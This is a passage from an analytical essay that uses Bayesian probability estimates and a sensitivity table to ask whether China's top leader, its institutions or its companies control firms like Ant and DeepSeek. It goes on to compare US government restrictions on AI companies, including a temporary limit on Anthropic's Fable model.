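The probability that the companies were in control falls from 33% to 7%, because the halt to Ant was eight times as likely if the leader was in control as if the companies were, and six times as likely if the institutions were. The halt is only weak evidence for the leader over the institutions, at a ratio of 4 to 3, because both had the means and a reason to stop Ant. It would take eight independent cases of that strength, all favoring the leader, to make the leader nine times as likely as the institutions. The crackdown doesn't supply them, because the actions against Alibaba, Didi and the rest followed from the same change in the political climate.

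Even the modest lead for Xi depends on choices that are easy to question:

| Version of the calculation | Top leader | Institutions | Companies | Leader and institutions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 53% | 40% | 7% | Not included |
| With a fourth candidate, at 0.8 | 35% | 26% | 4% | 35% |
| Ant as the one halt we heard of among ten disputes | 38% | 38% | 25% | Not included |
| Even chance that Ant says nothing about AI | 43% | 37% | 20% | Not included |

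The second row allows for overlap between the candidate explanations, which the first calculation treats as mutually exclusive. In Zhang's model, the leader delegates most decisions to the agencies. If the leader sets limits and the agencies choose the cases, a halt is just as likely as under personal rule. Adding this possibility, with the same 25% starting probability as the others, lowers the probability of personal rule to 35%, although the facts are unchanged.

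Selective reporting weakens the evidence more, because journalists write about the share sale that the authorities stopped and not about the disputes that companies quietly won. Suppose there were ten such disputes and that we would have heard of any halt among them. Even if companies win nine times out of ten, the chance of at least one halt is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the leader or the institutions have control instead, at least one halt is almost certain. The probability that companies have control is then a quarter, and the leader and the institutions split the rest equally. Companies did win some of these disputes, as Ant did earlier against the PBOC.

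The last row accounts for the differences between finance and AI. If there is an even chance that they make Ant's case irrelevant, each result moves halfway back to one third. The figure for the companies then rises from 7% to 20%, which seems closer to the truth for an AI developer. The halt of Ant's share sale is good evidence that the state can stop a listing, and DeepSeek reportedly plans one. It is much weaker evidence about who decides what DeepSeek trains or how it uses its models internally.

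### If Washington does it too

In June 2026 Kevin Xu, whose newsletter Interconnected had translated Ma's speech, compared the American government's treatment of its AI companies with China's crackdown. OpenAI needed the government to approve a list of customers before it could release a new product. The administration was interested in owning shares in AI companies. Two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on how to regulate AI, the government barred everyone who wasn't an American citizen from using the company's Fable model. Xu likened the essay to Ma's speech because each entrepreneur had asked for better regulation and gotten something worse.

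The resemblance rests partly on timing, which can be misleading. The Cairo Review reports that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon, whose cloud service hosts the model, had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic thought the problem was too small to justify the restriction. On that account, the essay may have had nothing to do with the restriction. Outsiders also could not easily tell who had made the decision. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials working out a procedure as they went along.

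Xu concedes that the analogy is imperfect and that things in America were "not that bad yet". Anthropic disputed the government's reasons in public, the restriction was temporary, and Song notes that the company had priced its share sale by mid-November. Alibaba thanked its regulator, and Ant had to return its investors' money. These contrasts show how much weaker Chinese companies are against the state than American ones. They don't show whether Chinese companies are facing Xi or a regulator, because a company that can't go to court is equally helpless against both.

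The American case therefore matters most for the 0.6 in the calculation. A government with independent courts, an elected legislature and quarrelling agencies also stopped a leading technology company at short notice and explained its decision badly. The comparison is less useful if this, too, was one president's decision. But if institutions can produce an abrupt halt without one-man rule, 0.6 is too low for them. Raising it to 0.8 gives the leader and the institutions 47% each.
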